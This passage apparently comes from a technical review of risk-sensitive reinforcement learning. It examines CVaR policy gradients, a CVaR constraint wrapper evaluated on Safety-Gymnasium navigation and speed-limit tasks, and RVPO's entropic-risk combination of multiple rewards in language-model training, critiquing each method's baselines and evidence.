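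For each episode, the method draws a starting level $u$ between 0 and $\beta$. After each reward, it calculates how much return the agent still needs to reach the predicted quantile, and finds the matching level in the next state. In its simplest form, the advantage of an action is $u$ minus the estimated probability of ending below the quantile. If $u=0.1$ and that probability is 0.04 after the action, the advantage is 0.06, so good episodes contribute to the policy update as well as bad ones.

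The experiments used 20 episodes per update and ten runs per method. At $\beta=0.1$ in a maze, the ordinary CVaR gradient had two tail episodes to work with. At $\beta=0.2$ in the other two tasks, it had four. Each task offers a risky option with random rewards:

- In the maze, the shortest path crosses a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30.
- In LunarLander, landing on the right adds noise with a standard deviation of 100.
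- In InvertedPendulum, noise with a standard deviation of 10 affects every step on one side.

The ordinary CVaR gradient failed in the maze. The combined method quickly learned to take the long, safe path, but return capping did not find it in every run. In LunarLander, only the combined method landed on the left nearly every time. In InvertedPendulum, the ordinary gradient learned to avoid the noisy side, but more slowly.

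These are small tasks designed to make the safe choice obvious, and Luo and Delage implemented the methods without PPO's clipping. They also do not settle whether the quantile updates converge to the best policy from an arbitrary start. Shrinking $\omega$ to zero during training restores the ordinary CVaR gradient and its flat regions, though the policy may have left those regions by then.

The objective can also become flat in the middle of an episode. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, note that under pure CVaR, later outcomes can stop affecting the objective once the agent has accumulated enough reward. For example, if the threshold is 1.5 and the agent has already collected 2, its later actions can't change the objective as long as no later reward is negative. A mixture of the mean and CVaR avoids this because its utility still increases with reward above the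 threshold. Flatness does less harm in a constraint, because the main reward still distinguishes between policies that meet the limit.

### Navigation with the wrapper

Lee and colleagues tested their wrapper on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark of simulated control tasks with safety costs. Four involve navigation and four limit a robot's speed. The simulator is deterministic, so they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every action, which ranges from −1 to 1, in both training and evaluation. All runs used $\beta=0.3$ and lasted between 5 and 18 million steps.

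The navigation tasks use the simplest agent in the benchmark, and each step that breaks a rule adds 1 to the cost. The table shows averages over the final ten episodes, each 500 steps long.

| Task | Training steps | Cost, PPO | Cost, wrapper | Reward, PPO | Reward, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 5 million | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 5 million | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
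| Goal | 10 million | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 5 million | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The wrapper removed all observed violations, but reward fell by 89% on Button and by 35% to 38% on Circle and Goal. An agent that hardly moves can also avoid most violations, so the Button result is weak evidence that the wrapper can combine safety with performance.

Lee and colleagues take the rise in reward on Push as a sign that constraints can guide an agent towards better behaviour. Another possible reason for the rise is that PPO trained poorly on this task, where its reward was only 0.93. The table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so readers can't tell from it which explanation is right.

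Ten episodes are also too few to support the claim that the method strictly prevents violations. If 26% of episodes contained a violation, ten in a row would still be free of violations about 5% of the time. The test conditions were narrow, because the agent returned to the same initial state after every episode and the evaluation used the policy's mean action, plus the added noise, instead of a random draw. The results therefore don't show how the agents would perform from a different initial state.

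These tasks hardly test CVaR either. With costs of 0 and 1, the CVaR at $\beta=0.3$ reaches its maximum of 1 once 30% of the steps are violations. The PPO agent violated the rules in 41% of steps on Circle, so its CVaR would stay at 1 until that share fell below 30%. The wrapper could get past this flat region because $t$ started at 0, where each violation incurs a penalty of $\lambda/0.3$.

If $t$ had started at −1, the correct quantile for that PPO agent, the modified reward would have been $r-\lambda$ at every step, violation or not. Setting the threshold to the observed quantile would help on Hopper but do harm here. Once violations are below 30%, only the ordinary penalty described earlier remains.

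### The choice of baseline

Unconstrained PPO is not trained to avoid costs, so beating it on safety shows only that the penalty works. Comparing the wrapper with PPO-Lagrangian, or with the wrapper itself at $\beta=1$, under the same limit, noise and number of steps would test whether the risk measure matters, but Lee and colleagues report no such comparison.

They do compare their results with published scores for other PPO-based methods in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark paper, and say that only their method had strictly zero violations. However, they did not rerun the other methods with the same noise, fixed initial state and cost limit of zero that they used for their own, and they do not state which cost limits the published methods used. A method that is allowed a cost of, say, 25 per episode is not trained to reduce that cost to zero. Without matching limits, the comparison does not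 show that the wrapper enforces constraints better.

### Speed limits

The four speed tasks are closer to the wrapper's intended use because speed is continuous. Each task's speed limit is half the top speed that an ordinary PPO agent reached.

| Task | Speed limit | Initial threshold speed $-t$ |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3.2096 | 1.3 |
| Hopper | 0.7402 | 0.1 |
| Swimmer | 0.2282 | 0 |
| Walker2d | 2.3415 | 0.975 |

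Lee and colleagues chose the initial values so that, at the given step size, $t$ could reach the limit within the training run. A user with a new task would need to make a similar choice. Lee and colleagues also tuned the step sizes on Hopper and Walker2d to make $t$ and $\lambda$ settle, so convergence on these two tasks is partly a result of that tuning. HalfCheetah and Swimmer are a fairer test of convergence.

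On all four tasks, $t$ and $\lambda$ eventually oscillated around steady values. The final threshold matched the speed exceeded by the fastest 30% of steps in 100 further episodes. Rewards became steadier during training, and the agents moved more cautiously than those trained with plain PPO.

The match shows that the update for $t$ works, but not that the policy keeps CVaR within the limit. If the threshold speed on Hopper is 0.70 and the steps above it average 0.80, $t$ is correct but the CVaR is 0.80, which is over the limit of 0.74. The paper presents these results as learning curves and speed distributions, without a table comparing CVaR values to the limits.

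The results also provide little evidence about rare events. Lee and colleagues chose $\beta=0.3$ partly to keep the problem solvable, and an average over the fastest 30% of steps includes a lot of ordinary behaviour. The small, independent noise at each step seldom produces a large disturbance. A test at $\beta=0.05$ with occasional strong pushes would provide more evidence about safety, but it would also be limited by the shortage of tail samples described above.

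### How the runs relate to the theorem

Runs of 5 to 18 million steps contain at most about 2,400 to 8,800 rollouts of 2,048 steps, and $t$ and $\lambda$ change once per rollout. Each of these updates uses eight fresh trajectories. If the step totals include those trajectories, there are only about 830 to 1,800 updates.

The convergence theorem needs far more rounds than this and gives no useful bound when $t$ and $\lambda$ have equal step sizes. The evaluation also used the agents at the end of training, not a policy from a random round. The stable curves are therefore encouraging evidence that the wrapper can work outside the theorem's conditions, but they do not test the theorem. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs long training and careful tuning of both step sizes.

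### Risk across several rewards in language-model training

Language-model training offers a setting in which the bad outcomes are always in the data. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train models whose responses receive several rewards at once, for example for accuracy and completeness. Averaging the rewards lets a high score on one hide a failure on another. RVPO first standardises each reward across several responses to the same prompt. It then combines the $M$ standardised rewards $Z_j$ of a response into

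$$-\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\right).$$

This is the entropic risk from the table of risk measures, with $k$ in place of $\eta$ and a randomly drawn reward in place of a random outcome. A response with standardised rewards of 2 and −2 has the same mean as one with two zeros, but at $k=1$ it scores −1.3 instead of 0. RVPO has no CVaR constraint, threshold or multiplier. Since each response receives all $M$ rewards, the sample always includes the lowest one.

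Montero and colleagues trained models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on medical questions and tested them on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with grading criteria. At the largest size, RVPO scored 0.254 on average over five runs, against 0.207 for GDPO, which averages the standardised rewards. These figures use the best of six checkpoints in each run, chosen by HealthBench score. At the end of training, RVPO scored 0.217 and GDPO 0.042. A simpler baseline with one overall grade per response was the strongest alternative, reaching 0.242 at its best checkpoint. RVPO's lead over it is smaller than the variation between runs.

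Giving more weight to the lowest reward can also amplify grading errors. When Montero and colleagues replaced one reward with pure noise, RVPO gave that reward 1.19 times the weight it would have under equal weighting, while a strict minimum gave it 2.1 times.
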